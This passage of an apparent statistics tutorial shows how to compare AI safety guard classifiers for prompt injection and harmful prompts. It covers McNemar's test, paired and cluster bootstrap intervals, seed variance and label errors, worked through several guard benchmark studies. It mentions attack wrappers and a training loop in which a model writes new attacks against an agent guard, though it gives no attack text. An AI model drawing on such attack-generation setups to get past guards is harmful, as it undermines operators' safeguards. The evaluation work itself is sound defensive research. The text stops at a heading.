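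The test compares the guards' recall on harmful rows and their false-alarm rates on benign rows. Splitting by class means running two tests, but the exact p for benign rows is still below 0.001 after doubling it to correct for this. Missed harmful rows and false alarms have different consequences in almost every deployment, so it makes sense to plan both tests from the start.

The result for harmful rows is inconclusive. A's recall is five points higher, but only 40 harmful rows are discordant. If the split stayed at 5 to 3, the chi-squared version would reach significance at about 62 discordant rows, which would require about 310 harmful rows instead of 200.

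### The size of the difference

The standard 95% interval for the paired difference in accuracy uses the same counts as the test:

delta ± 1.96 × √(m − (n_B − n_A)² / n) / n

Other formulas exist, and NCSS's *Two Correlated Proportions (McNemar Test)*, the documentation for a statistics package, lists four. The next table uses the Bonett–Price interval, which performed well in Arawjo's simulations. For the benign and harmful rows, n is the number of rows in each class.

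| | B minus A (points) | Bonett–Price 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all rows | +1.0 | −0.7 to +2.7 |
| Correct on benign rows | +2.5 | +1.1 to +3.9 |
| Correct on harmful rows | −5.0 | −11.2 to +1.3 |

The largest difference in this table has the second-weakest support, after the overall difference. B could be missing eleven percentage points more of the attacks, which an operator who read only the p-value of 0.15 might overlook.

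McNemar's test and the intervals for AUPRC and F1 provide different information. The test compares the guards' correctness at the threshold the application will use. Its exact version needs no large-sample approximation, and anyone can recompute it from the two counts. But it doesn't use the scores themselves, so it can't show which guard ranks prompts better or which would do better at another threshold. It also doesn't test F1, because true negatives count towards accuracy but not towards F1.

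### A randomization test for F1

Yeh (2000), in *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences*, explains why coin-toss tests work for recall but not for precision or F1. For recall, each harmful row is one trial, because a guard either catches it or misses it. Precision has no fixed set of trials, because its denominator is the number of rows a guard flags, and each guard flags a different set. F1 has the same problem because it combines precision with recall.

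Yeh's solution is a paired randomization test. If the two guards are interchangeable, a flag that only one of them raised could just as well have come from the other. For guards with yes-or-no verdicts, the test works like this:

1. Compute the F1 delta on the original verdicts.
2. For each discordant row, toss a fair coin and swap the two guards' verdicts if it lands heads.
3. Recompute both F1 scores and the delta.
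4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and count how often the new delta is at least as far from zero as the original one.

The p-value is that count plus 1, divided by the number of repetitions plus 1. With up to 20 discordant items, Yeh tries every combination of swaps (at most 1,048,576), and the p-value is the share of combinations that are counted. With more than 20, he draws 1,048,576 combinations at random. If the metric is accuracy instead of F1, trying every combination gives the exact McNemar p-value.

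In the running example, the F1 delta is 0.011 and the randomized deltas have a standard deviation of about 0.023. The p-value is therefore about 0.6, compared with 0.28 from McNemar's test. B's advantage is weaker in F1 than in accuracy because F1 puts more weight on the harmful rows, where B does worse.

Pairing can make a large difference to the p-value. Yeh compared two methods for finding grammatical relations in text, with precisions of 49% and 64%. A chi-squared test that treated their results as independent gave a p-value between 0.10 and 0.20, while the randomization test gave one below 0.04. *LLMs Accelerate Annotation for Medical Information Extraction* (2023) uses the same approach to compare labeling methods on precision, recall and F1.

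The null hypothesis here is that the guards are interchangeable, which is a stronger claim than equal F1. A and B clearly aren't interchangeable, given their false-alarm rates, but the F1 delta doesn't reflect that difference because the extra misses offset it.

### Thirty pairs of guards

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* computes its 30 pairwise p-values with the exact McNemar test. On one test set of 5,924 prompts from nine public sources, Mamba-GPU was right and WildGuard wrong on 1,962 prompts, while the reverse was true on 130, giving a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁰. The counts are more useful than the p-value because they give the size of the difference. Mamba-GPU was 30.9 percentage points more accurate, with a 95% interval of about 29.6 to 32.2.

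Mamba's lead over WildGuard probably comes partly from its familiarity with the sources of the test prompts. The researchers had fine-tuned Mamba on other prompts from the same nine sources, but they used WildGuard as released. McNemar's test can't identify the cause of the lead, and even a very small p-value wouldn't show that the result applies to other kinds of prompts.

The one pair that was not significant, Mamba and PromptGuard, is more interesting. On a set of 3,196 harmful and 100 benign prompts, Mamba alone was right on 59 and PromptGuard alone on 81. The paper calls the two models "statistically indistinguishable" on this set. It also reports that PromptGuard flagged all 100 benign prompts and that Mamba let 58 of them through. This is enough to split the counts by class:

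| | Only Mamba right | Only PromptGuard right | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 59 | 81 | 0.076 |
| Benign prompts | 58 | 0 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Harmful prompts | 1 | 81 | 3 × 10⁻²³ |

The guards differ greatly on both classes, but in opposite directions, so the two differences nearly cancel. The paper warns that the models are not interchangeable in deployment because of PromptGuard's false alarms. The per-class tests support the same conclusion and also show that Mamba misses 80 more attacks than PromptGuard.

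The same study compares its lightweight classifiers with each other. On the set of 5,924 prompts, LightGBM, a classifier built from decision trees, correctly classified 94 that a support vector machine got wrong, and the support vector machine correctly classified 54 that LightGBM got wrong. The exact p-value is 0.0013, but the difference in accuracy is only 0.7 points, with an interval of about 0.3 to 1.1. By contrast, a five-point difference in recall in the running example had a p-value of 0.15. The study prints McNemar p-values next to differences in F1, although the test applies to accuracy. Differences in accuracy and F1 usually favor the same classifier on a set like this one, with 53% harmful prompts, but a p-value for the F1 difference would require the randomization test.

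### Semalith and the result carried over to a new version

Semalith is a small classifier for prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions), general harm and topics that banks must monitor. *Semalith v1.4* (Addagada, 2026) uses the continuity-corrected McNemar test to compare the previous version, 1.3, with Meta's PromptGuard-2. The paper gives the number of benchmarks as 16, but the results it lists add up to 20, with four wins for Semalith, 14 for PromptGuard-2 and two differences that are not significant.

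Many of these benchmarks contain only attacks, so McNemar's test on them compares only recall. PromptGuard-2 flags 96% of the harmless prompts in one benchmark for AI agents, and as Addagada himself points out, a guard that flags so much will win almost any attack-only benchmark. Counting wins across the benchmarks would therefore help little in choosing which guard to deploy.

He did not have row-by-row predictions for version 1.4, but he argues that the conclusions should carry over because the two versions differ by at most 1.3 points on five of the benchmarks. His results table contains larger changes on other benchmarks. F1 on ToxicChat fell from 0.624 to 0.538, and recall on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, fell from 0.916 to 0.885.

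Even a limit of 1.3 points would not be enough for close results. On WildJailbreak, version 1.3 was right on 1,873 of 2,000 rows and PromptGuard-2 on 1,833 (χ² = 5.5, p = 0.019). These figures imply about 276 discordant rows, split roughly 158 to 118. If version 1.4 were right on seven fewer rows than version 1.3, or 0.35 points, the result would no longer be significant, and a drop of 1.3 points would be 26 rows.

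The accuracy of the new version would not show whether the difference is significant either, because the same totals can come from very different splits of the rows where the models disagree. In the running example, A is right on 920 rows and B on 930. They could disagree on as few as 10 rows, all in B's favor, or on as many as 150, split 80 to 70 in B's favor. The exact p would be 0.002 in the first case and 0.46 in the second.

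The step is reasonable for lopsided results. On ToxicChat, version 1.3 was right on 4,313 of 4,793 rows and PromptGuard-2 on 408, so version 1.4 would have to fail on thousands more rows to lose its lead. Addagada makes a similar argument in comparing version 1.3 with Llama Guard 3, where he also lacked row-by-row predictions. Their recalls on the 1,501 attacks in HackaPrompt were 0.994 and 0.084. Version 1.3 missed only about nine attacks, so Llama Guard 3 alone can have been right on at most about nine. This puts χ² above 1,300 however the two models' errors overlap, which supports his figure of "more than 1,000". He marks the closer comparisons as pending.

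The carried-over results are therefore believable where the gap is very large but unsupported where it is small. Running version 1.4 on the benchmarks would settle the remaining comparisons, and Addagada estimates that his whole evaluation takes less than four hours on one GPU.

### Whether to report intervals alone

*Headline metrics, operating-point pinpoints, and statistical apparatus* (2026), a design document for a project on detecting prompt injections, rules out significance tests, including McNemar's test and the DeLong test, which compares areas under ROC curves. The project instead reports paired bootstrap intervals for every difference and the minimum detectable effect. The researchers argue that a verdict of "significant" or "not significant" misleads readers, while intervals "carry strictly more information". They also say that no correction for multiple comparisons is needed,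 because there are no tests to correct.

The argument that intervals give more information than p-values is mostly right. An interval of −0.7 to +2.7 points shows that guard B might be anywhere from slightly less accurate than A to nearly three points more accurate, while a p-value of 0.28 doesn't show that range. Intervals also make it harder to mistake LightGBM's 0.7-point lead for an important one.

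The argument about multiple comparisons is weaker, because a reader who checks twenty intervals for those that exclude zero is in effect running twenty tests. This is why Gemini's lead over Grok looked firmer in the bootstrap interval than in the corrected p-value.

McNemar's test is most useful alongside the bootstrap when there are few discordant rows. Suppose two guards disagree on only four of 100 rows, and B is right on all four. The percentile bootstrap interval for the accuracy difference runs from +0.01 to +0.08, which suggests that B is better, but no resample could favor A because no row does. If each guard were equally likely to be right on a discordant row, the same guard would be right on all four one time in eight. The exact p is therefore 0.125, and even mid-p is 0.0625.

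Berenson and Koppel consider simplicity the test's main advantage over an interval, since the binomial distribution gives an exact result. With four discordant rows, the test also prevents the wrong conclusion that the bootstrap interval would lead to, but a more accurate interval would prevent it too. The Bonett–Price interval for these 100 rows is about −0.007 to +0.086, which includes zero and still shows how large B's lead could be.

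F1 has no equally well-tested interval for small samples, so the randomization test is harder to replace. If the four rows are all harmful, only 2 of the 16 possible swap combinations give an F1 delta as large as the observed one, so the p-value is again 0.125. With a few dozen discordant rows or fewer, it makes sense to report the F1 interval with this p-value and the discordant counts for each class.

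## Related rows, training seeds and labels: what a row-level interval leaves out

The row bootstrap and McNemar's test both treat rows as independent. Many guard test sets violate this assumption because their builders paraphrase one harmful request twenty times, paste the same text into several attack templates, or translate one prompt into ten languages. A guard that misses one variant will probably miss others, so twenty variants give less information than twenty unrelated prompts.

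### The design effect

The design effect measures how much the variance of an average grows because the rows come in groups:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of rows per group and r is the within-group correlation. r is 0 if rows in the same group are no more alike than rows from different groups, and 1 if all rows in a group give the same result. Dividing the number of rows by the design effect gives the number of independent rows that would carry the same information.

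If the 1,000 rows of the running example were 20 variants each of 50 requests, with r = 0.3, the design effect would be 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The test set would then be equivalent to about 150 independent rows. The standard error of the accuracy delta would grow by a factor of √6.7, from 0.0084 to 0.0216, and the delta's 95% interval would widen from [−0.006, +0.026] to [−0.032, +0.052].

Writing more variants of the same requests would hardly help. Even with unlimited variants, 50 requests would be worth only 50/0.3, or 167, independent rows. Using 100 requests with ten variants each would make 1,000 rows worth 270 independent ones.

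When comparing two guards, r is the correlation of the row-by-row differences, which are +1 if only B is right, −1 if only A is right and 0 otherwise. It can be much lower than the correlation of either guard's own results. For example, a request that both guards miss in all 20 variants makes each guard's own results look strongly correlated but adds only zeros to the differences. But if A has trained on a template and B has not, most variants of that template may favor A, and r will be high.

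### Resampling whole groups

The cluster bootstrap works like the paired bootstrap but draws groups instead of rows:

1. Assign every row to a group, such as the request or document it came from.
2. Draw as many groups as there are in the test set, at random with replacement.
3. Take every row of each drawn group, twice if the group came up twice, and compute delta on those rows.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and read off the percentiles.

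Resampling whole groups of related rows works for accuracy, F1 and AUPRC. If every group contains only harmful or only benign rows, the researcher can draw the harmful and benign groups separately. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because paraphrases of one question are not independent.

For accuracy, a formula gives almost the same result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for benchmarks with several questions about one passage or translations of one question. If dᵢ is the difference on row i, the clustered standard error of delta is

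SE = √(Σ over groups of [Σ over rows in the group of (dᵢ − delta)]²) / n

The formula captures the correlation between rows by adding their deviations before squaring, so deviations in the same direction accumulate. Another option is a mixed model, which estimates a shared effect for each group. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that this model uses one pooled variance for all groups, so it can be inaccurate if some groups are much more uniform than others. Miller's formula doesn't have this problem.

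Both the cluster bootstrap and the clustered standard error need a reasonable number of groups. If there are five groups and B leads in all of them, no resample can favor A, yet one of two equally good guards would lead in all five groups one time in sixteen. With few groups, the bootstrap also underestimates the variance between them. Even if the groups were equally large and the differences normally distributed, which is a favorable case, a nominal 95% interval would cover the true delta only about 84% of the time with five groups, 90% with ten and 93% with twenty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, by Bowyer and colleagues, also reports that intervals from clustered standard errors fail in small evaluations.

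With only a few groups of similar size, a better method is to compute one delta per group and use a t-interval, which widens to account for the small number of values. With five groups, it extends 2.78 standard errors on either side instead of 1.96. It will often be too wide to show which model is better, which accurately reflects how little evidence five groups provide.

### McNemar's test on grouped rows

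McNemar's p-value is usually too small when rows are related, because the test treats every discordant row as independent. On the 800 benign rows of the running example, only B is right on 25 and only A is right on 5, which gives an exact p of 0.0003. Suppose those 30 rows were five variants each of six requests, with B ahead on five requests and A on one. The data would then contain only six independent results, split 5 to 1, and the exact p would be 0.22. The p-value can also be too large if rows that favor A and rows that favor B tend to occur in the same groups, but this is less common.

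The randomization test used for F1 fixes this problem if it swaps the two guards' verdicts for whole groups at a time. For accuracy, it needs only the net count for each group, D = (rows only B got right) − (rows only A got right), and it flips the signs of these counts at random. With many groups, a chi-squared approximation is enough:

χ² = (ΣD)² / ΣD²

If no group has more than one discordant row, this is the ordinary McNemar statistic.

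In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested ways of rescuing a robot arm from failing attempts, running each scene three times with and without the rescue. They warn that McNemar's p-values may be too small because the test treats the repeats as independent, so they base their conclusions on intervals from a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole scenes.

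### A test set built from five wrappers

In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own defence, CASCADE, which screens text for language models that use external tools. They tested a set of pattern-matching rules and a longer pipeline that also compares text with known attacks. Of the 5,000 records in the test set, 3,281 consist of another text inside one of five fixed wrappers. The researchers matched the wrapped texts to their originals to sort the records into 1,286 lineage groups, each containing a text, its duplicates and its wrapped copies.

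They report intervals for each configuration's own scores, computed once from single records and once by resampling lineage groups:

| | Estimate | Record-level 95% interval | Group-level 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, recall | 61.05% | 59.42 to 62.66 | 58.1 to 64.0 |
| Rules, false-alarm rate | 6.05% | 4.96 to 7.36 | 4.0 to 8.2 |
| Pipeline, recall | 94.77% | 93.98 to 95.46 | 93.7 to 95.7 |
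| Pipeline, false-alarm rate | 11.70% | 10.18 to 13.42 | 9.6 to 13.9 |

Squaring the ratio of the interval widths gives a rough design effect of 3 for the rules and 1.8 for the pipeline. The effect is larger for the rules because they gave each of the 747 benign texts the same verdict alone and in a wrapper, so the wrapped copies added no information about the false-alarm rate. The pipeline changed its verdict on 144 of those texts.

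The paper gives no group-level interval for the difference between the configurations. On benign records, the pipeline raised 143 false alarms that the rules did not, and the rules raised 57 that the pipeline did not, which gives a McNemar χ² of 36.1. The design effect would have to exceed nine for this result to lose significance at the 5% level. The largest lineage group has eleven records and the average group has about four, so the difference is almost certainly real on texts like these.

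Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş did recount another comparison by group. Placing a malicious text in a wrapper turned a miss into a detection in 324 pairs of records and a detection into a miss in 25. Counted by original text, the numbers were 87 and 18. With the continuity correction, χ² falls from 254.5 to 44, which is still very strong evidence that the wrappers make attacks easier to detect.

Resampling lineage groups doesn't capture how much the results depend on the choice of wrappers, because nearly every resample contains all five. The group-level intervals in the table therefore apply to new texts in the same mix of wrappers. On the 1,255 distinct texts without a wrapper, the pipeline's recall is 85.84% and its false-alarm rate is 21.13%, both far outside those intervals. Resampling wrappers would address new wrappers, but five are too few for a reliable interval. The group to resample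 should depend on whether the claim is meant to cover new requests, new templates or new attack sources.

The pipeline also broke independence between rows by changing its thresholds after a warm-up period. As a result, it blocked twelve malicious texts early in the run but only referred identical copies to a human later. No resampling method corrects for this, so the researcher has to reset the guard before each row or repeat the run in several random orders.

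### Episodes, scenarios and policy templates

In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) train guards that block an AI agent's tool calls when they violate a written policy, such as a limit on transfers. Each test episode consists of a user request and the calls the agent proposes in response. Several episodes share a scenario, a simulated environment with its own tools and data.

Each guard trains for ten rounds, in which a language model writes new attacks using an archive of strategies. The archive stays fixed for one guard and grows for the other as new strategies prove useful. Shang and colleagues compared the two guards on the share of violating episodes in which a forbidden call went through. They drew 20,000 paired resamples of episodes, then 20,000 of whole scenarios. The out-of-domain test uses scenarios from groups that supplied no training data.

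| Growing minus fixed archive (points) | Difference | Episode-level 95% interval | Scenario-level 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain, 535 episodes | −2.62 | −4.11 to −1.31 | −4.17 to −1.21 |
| Out-of-domain, 152 episodes | −1.32 | −3.29 to 0.00 | −3.37 to 0.00 |

Grouping episodes by scenario hardly changes the results here. In-domain, the growing archive fixed 15 misses and introduced one, and these 16 discordant episodes came from 15 different scenarios. The exact McNemar test by episode gives p = 0.0005, and a test that flips whole scenarios gives p = 0.0009. Out-of-domain, only two episodes are discordant and both favor the growing archive, so one end of the interval is exactly zero and the exact McNemar p is 0.5.

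Policy family may be a more important grouping than scenario. Shang and colleagues built all the policies from templates in ten families, and a single family, rules that protect certain account numbers, accounts for eight of the net 14 in-domain corrections and both out-of-domain corrections. The result is therefore well supported for new scenarios with the same policy families, but much less so for new kinds of policy.

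### Fixed guards and training methods

All of the intervals above compare two particular guards, which is what an operator choosing between two released models needs. A researcher may want to make a broader claim, for example that a growing archive produces better guards than a fixed one. But training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, that depend on a starting number called the seed, and another seed would have produced a somewhat different guard.

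If S is the number of training runs per method, the variance of the average delta is roughly

variance of delta = variance between seeds / S + variance from the test rows

More test rows reduce only the second term. Shang and colleagues ran each training method once and state that their intervals don't measure variation between runs. An interval that included this variation would contain zero if the in-domain delta had a standard deviation of more than about 1.1 points, or six episodes, across pairs of runs. One pair of runs isn't enough to estimate that standard deviation.

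The advantage also depends on which verdicts count as blocking. In 13 of the 15 corrected episodes, the fixed-archive guard had flagged the call for verification but had not blocked it. If verification counts as blocking, the fixed-archive guard has one fewer miss than the other guard on each test set.

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained each of their prompt-injection detectors with five seeds. They then retrained two of them, DistilBERT and DeBERTa, with 419 additional benign prompts that resemble attacks. They measured the change in false alarms on two benign test sets, one of prompts written for the benchmark and the other of 872 security-related prompts from public collections.

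| | Change in false-alarm rate | Row bootstrap 95% interval | t-test p | Wilcoxon p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, written prompts | −0.480 | −0.515 to −0.445 | 0.0002 | 0.0625 |
| DeBERTa, public prompts | −0.004 | −0.014 to +0.005 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| DistilBERT, written prompts | −0.472 | −0.504 to −0.438 | 0.0003 | 0.0625 |
| DistilBERT, public prompts | −0.071 | −0.084 to −0.058 | 0.13 | 0.125 |

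The two tests use the five paired differences, one per seed. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks of the positive and negative ones. The number of possible sign patterns limits how small the p-value can be, as in Du's experiment with three seeds. Five differences have 32 sign patterns, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. Six seeds would lower this to 0.031. The t-test has no such limit, but it assumes that the differences are roughly normal, and five values are too few to confirm this.

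The last row of the table shows how misleading a row-level interval can be when comparing training methods. The bootstrap interval for DistilBERT on public prompts lies well below zero. But the Wilcoxon p of 0.125 implies that false alarms fell for only four of the five seeds and rose slightly for the other. The t-test implies an interval of about −0.17 to +0.03, eight times as wide as the bootstrap interval. Shire and Kim treat the seed-level tests as the right ones here and call the reduction suggestive. They are right, because the bootstrap interval covers only these ten trained models.

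Variation between seeds can be negligible on one test set and large on another. DeBERTa's F1 on ordinary test data had a standard deviation of only 0.0008 across seeds. Its false-alarm rate on the public prompts averaged 0.314, with a standard deviation of 0.053. That is more than three times the standard error for a single run on the 872 rows, which is about 0.016. A single training run could easily have produced a rate of 0.26 or 0.37.

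Shire and Kim also leave out bootstrap intervals for the area under the ROC curve, because they consider the bootstrap unreliable near the maximum of 1 and both detectors score above 0.997. They report the standard deviation across seeds instead, but this doesn't replace the interval, because every seed used the same test rows. A third detector in the benchmark, a logistic regression, converged to the same model for all five seeds. Its standard deviation is therefore zero, but its score would still change on new rows.

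Even a fixed guard may give different verdicts when it runs again. CASCADE can consult a Llama 3 model, which gave inconsistent verdicts in 23 of 360 groups of identical texts even at temperature 0. A simple check is to run guard A twice and count the rows on which the two runs differ. If the runs differ on 30 rows, a 40 to 30 split of discordant rows between A and B is hard to interpret. Averaging several runs reduces this noise, but the repeats for one row must stay together as a group. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, offers clustered standard errors because treating repeats as independent makes the standard error too small.

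### Wrong labels among the discordant rows

Every interval and test so far is computed as if the labels were correct. Correcting a wrong label on a row where both guards gave the same verdict changes both accuracies equally, so delta stays the same. On a discordant row, the correction makes one guard's verdict wrong and the other's right, so the gap in correct verdicts changes by two.

In the running example, B alone is right on 40 rows and A alone on 30. Suppose reviewers find that the labels are wrong on nine of B's 40 rows and three of A's 30. Correcting these 12 labels out of 1,000 puts A ahead, with 40 − 9 + 3 = 34 rows for B and 30 − 3 + 9 = 36 for A. F1 can be even more sensitive. If three of the prompts labeled benign that only A flagged were really harmful, A's F1 would rise from 0.800 to 0.809 and B's would fall from 0.811 to 0.804.

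Label errors that don't favor either guard tend to shrink the gap between them. Errors that match one guard's tendencies can create a gap, for instance if the same model labeled the test set and that guard's training data. In AgentPolicyForge, Claude Sonnet 5 supplied the training labels and proposed the test labels, which a human reviewer checked. This doesn't favor either AgentPolicyForge guard over the other, since both were trained on labels from the same model, but it could help them against guards from other developers.

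An audit of randomly chosen rows is a weak check on a small difference. Two annotators independently reviewed 200 of the benign prompts in PIDS-Bench and agreed on whether 199 were benign. Shire and Kim take the one disagreement as a label-error rate of 0.5%, but two annotators can agree that a label is wrong. The first annotator judged three of the 200 prompts not clearly benign (1.5%, with a 95% interval of 0.5% to 4.3%). In the running example, an error rate anywhere in that range could be harmless or decisive, depending on how many errors fall on discordant rows. A random sample of 200 rows would include only about 14 of the 70 discordant rows.

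Wrong labels may be more common among discordant rows, because ambiguous prompts tend to split the guards. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş read eight of the 143 benign records that only the pipeline flagged. One explicitly asked for software to take over a vehicle's controls, so its benign label was wrong. Eight records are too few to estimate an error rate. If one in eight of the 143 labels were wrong, about 18 records would leave the benign set, and the split would still be 125 to 57 against the pipeline.

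For a close comparison, it is therefore more efficient to relabel only the discordant rows, but all of them. The annotators should follow the written definition of harm without seeing the original labels or the guards' verdicts. Mixing in some rows on which the guards agree keeps the annotators from assuming that every item is a hard case. Two people should label each row independently, with a third settling disagreements, and "undecidable" should be an allowed answer. The researcher then recomputes the two counts, the interval and McNemar's test. For the undecidable rows, it is enough to calculate delta twice, giving all of them first to A and then to B. If the sign of delta changes, the labels are not good enough to rank the guards.

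This procedure gives the exact accuracy difference under the new labels. F1 also depends slightly on the labels of rows where the guards agree, so a sample of those rows needs checking too. The corrected labels shouldn't be used to report either guard's accuracy, because label errors remain on all the other rows.

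## What it shows when two guards' own intervals do not overlap

Many papers report a 95% interval for each guard's score but none for the differences between guards. Readers then often call a difference decisive only if the two guards' intervals do not overlap. This rule is stricter than checking whether the interval for the difference excludes zero. With a reasonable amount of data, intervals that don't overlap imply a statistically significant difference. The difference may also be significant when the intervals overlap, although many people read overlap as a tie.

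That misreading is common. *A Cautionary Note on the Use of Error Bars* (Lanzante, 2005) found 17 articles in one year of the *Journal of Climate* that used error bars to compare two samples, and only two of them applied a correct two-sample test.

### Why non-overlap implies a significant difference

Let SE_A and SE_B be the standard errors of the two guards' scores, and let r be the correlation between those scores over repeated test sets. Two normal-theory 95% intervals fail to overlap when

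|delta| > 1.96 × (SE_A + SE_B)

The difference is significant at the 5% level when

|delta| > 1.96 × SE_delta

The variance identity behind the paired bootstrap gives

SE_delta² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B

A correlation is never below −1, so the right-hand side is at most SE_A² + SE_B² + 2 × SE_A × SE_B, which is (SE_A + SE_B)². SE_delta therefore never exceeds SE_A + SE_B, and any delta large enough to separate the two intervals is also significant. A reader can rely on this without knowing how the guards' errors overlap.

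*On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap* (Schenker and Gentleman, 2001) compares the overlap rule with the standard test for independent estimates. It represents SE_A and SE_B as the short sides of a right triangle and SE_delta as the hypotenuse. The overlap rule compares delta with the sum of the two short sides, while the standard test compares it with the hypotenuse. For scores with correlation r, the angle between the two sides has cosine r. A positive correlation narrows the angle and shortens the third side, so the gap between the rule and the test grows.

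### Why overlap does not imply a tie

Lanzante gives an example with a mean of 3.0 from observations and 0.0 from a climate model, each with a standard error of 1. Intervals of two standard errors run from 1 to 5 and from −2 to 2, so they overlap between 1 and 2. The difference has a standard error of 1.41, so its interval runs from 0.18 to 5.82 and excludes zero.

The same thing happens in the running example, where guard A is right on 95.0% of the 800 benign rows and guard B on 97.5%. Their intervals, 93.5% to 96.5% and 96.4% to 98.6%, overlap by about a tenth of a point. The overlap rule would therefore leave undecided whether B has the lower false-alarm rate, although McNemar's exact test gives p = 0.0003 for the difference.

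### How strict the rule is

If both guards have the same standard error s, their intervals just touch when delta is 3.92s. The standard error of delta is s × √(2(1 − r)), so the z-value when the intervals touch is 3.92 / √(2(1 − r)). The last column of the next table gives the confidence level each guard's interval would need for non-overlap to match an ordinary 5% test.

| Correlation of the two scores | z when 95% intervals just touch | Two-sided p | Matching interval level |
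|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.77 | 0.006 | 83% |
| 0.25 | 3.20 | 0.001 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 3.92 | 0.00009 | 67% |
| 0.75 | 5.54 | 0.00000003 | 51% |

In the running example, the correlation is 0.50 for accuracy and 0.47 for F1. The two guards' F1 intervals, 0.757 to 0.843 and 0.767 to 0.854, would separate only if the difference in F1 reached about 0.086, while the paired interval would exclude zero at about 0.045. For accuracy, the separate intervals would stop overlapping at a difference of 3.3 percentage points, and the paired interval would exclude zero at 1.6.

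With more rows, the overlap rule can also detect the same delta as the paired test. It needs 2/(1 − r) times as many, where r is the correlation, so twice as many at r = 0 and four times as many at r = 0.5.

Requiring the two intervals to separate misses many real differences. Suppose the true difference is just large enough for the ordinary test to detect it in 80% of test sets. The intervals would separate in about 51% of test sets if the guards' scores were independent, and in only 13% if the scores had a correlation of 0.5.

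### Intervals drawn to match a test

If 95% intervals are too wide for judging differences by eye, one solution is to draw narrower ones. The general formula for the multiplier that replaces 1.96 is

c = 1.96 × SE_delta / (SE_A + SE_B)

When the two scores are independent and have equal standard errors, the standard-error multiplier c is 1.39, which gives an 83% interval. *Beliefs about Lying and Spreading of Dishonesty*, a study of dice games, adjusts its error bars this way so that non-overlap corresponds to p ≤ 0.05.

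*Contrasting Diversity Values* supports the formula with simulations that drew pairs of samples from populations with the same mean. In one typical setting with 10,000 repetitions, the 95% intervals overlapped 99.5% of the time, so the overlap rule had a false-positive rate of about 0.5% instead of 5%. The 84% intervals overlapped 95.4% of the time.

Both levels assume independent estimates. *Confidence intervals for dependent data* (Afshartous and Preston, 2010) extends the method to correlated estimates with unequal variances. For F1 in the running example, the matching level is about 69%. Two 84% intervals would still be too strict, because they would separate only at a delta of about 0.062.

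This makes matching intervals awkward for guard benchmarks. Ten guards form 45 pairs, each with its own correlation, so a single confidence level can't match the test for all of them. Choosing a level also requires SE_delta, and a researcher who has that can report the interval for the difference instead.

*Inference by eye* (Cumming, 2008) gives a rule of thumb that p is about 0.05 when two ordinary 95% intervals overlap by about half of one arm (the distance from the estimate to one end). This again applies only to independent means. At a correlation of 0.5, p reaches 0.05 when the intervals overlap by a whole arm, with each guard's score at the edge of the other's interval.

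Experts often overlook this condition. In *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (2005), 473 journal authors adjusted a figure until two means looked just significantly different. Their answers suggest that many did not realize that it matters whether the means are independent.

### Ten guards on 1,445 prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran ten guards on 1,445 prompts. The paper gives a bootstrap interval for each guard's accuracy and uses McNemar's test to compare pairs. The top three were:

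| Guard | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.3% | 83.4 to 87.1 |
| WildGuard-7B | 82.8% | 80.8 to 84.8 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 81.0% | 78.9 to 83.0 |

Young reports p < 0.001 for every comparison with Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard's interval doesn't overlap with that of IBM's Granite Guardian, so the difference between them must be significant at the 5% level. The accuracies also limit the p-value. Qwen3Guard was wrong on 213 prompts and Granite Guardian on 275, so at most 488 rows are discordant. The gap is 62 rows, so McNemar's χ² is at least 62²/488 = 7.9 and p is at most 0.005. A weak positive correlation between their errors would bring p below 0.001. The other seven guards scored 62.4% or less, so their differences from Qwen3Guard are not in doubt.

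WildGuard's and Qwen3Guard's intervals overlap between 83.4% and 84.8%. The guards differ by 2.5 points, or about 36 rows, and the intervals would separate only at about 3.8 points. The reported p-value could still be right, depending on the number of discordant rows. McNemar's χ² is 36² divided by that number and must exceed 10.83 for p < 0.001, so there can be at most about 120 discordant rows.

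| Correlation of the two guards' errors | Discordant rows | McNemar p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 388 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 195 | 0.01 |
| 0.69 | 120 | 0.001 |

With 120 discordant rows, WildGuard would have to be wrong on about 170 of the 213 prompts that Qwen3Guard got wrong. That is possible, since some attacks defeated most of the guards. But Young's results section doesn't give the discordant counts, so readers can't confirm the p-value. A correlation of only about 0.13 would make the difference significant at the 5% level, so Qwen3Guard's lead on this mix of prompts is probably real even if the claim of p < 0.001 is too strong.

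WildGuard may also have been missing some rows. Its reported accuracy on the 145 prompts written for the study is 41.5%, but 60 correct answers out of 145 would be 41.4% and 61 would be 42.1%. The published percentages are consistent if ten benign prompts are missing. WildGuard would then be right on 459 of 500 benign prompts (91.8%) and 729 of 935 harmful ones (78.0%), or 1,188 of 1,435 overall (82.8%). The split by source gives the same total, with 56 of 135 prompts written for the study (41.5%) and 1,132 of 1,300 public ones (87.1%). Qwen3Guard's lead on the shared rows would be between 34 and 44 correct answers, depending on how it did on the missing ten, and the limit on discordant rows would be between about 107 and 179. Reporting the two discordant counts and the number of matched rows would remove this uncertainty.

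### When a rival's score falls inside one interval

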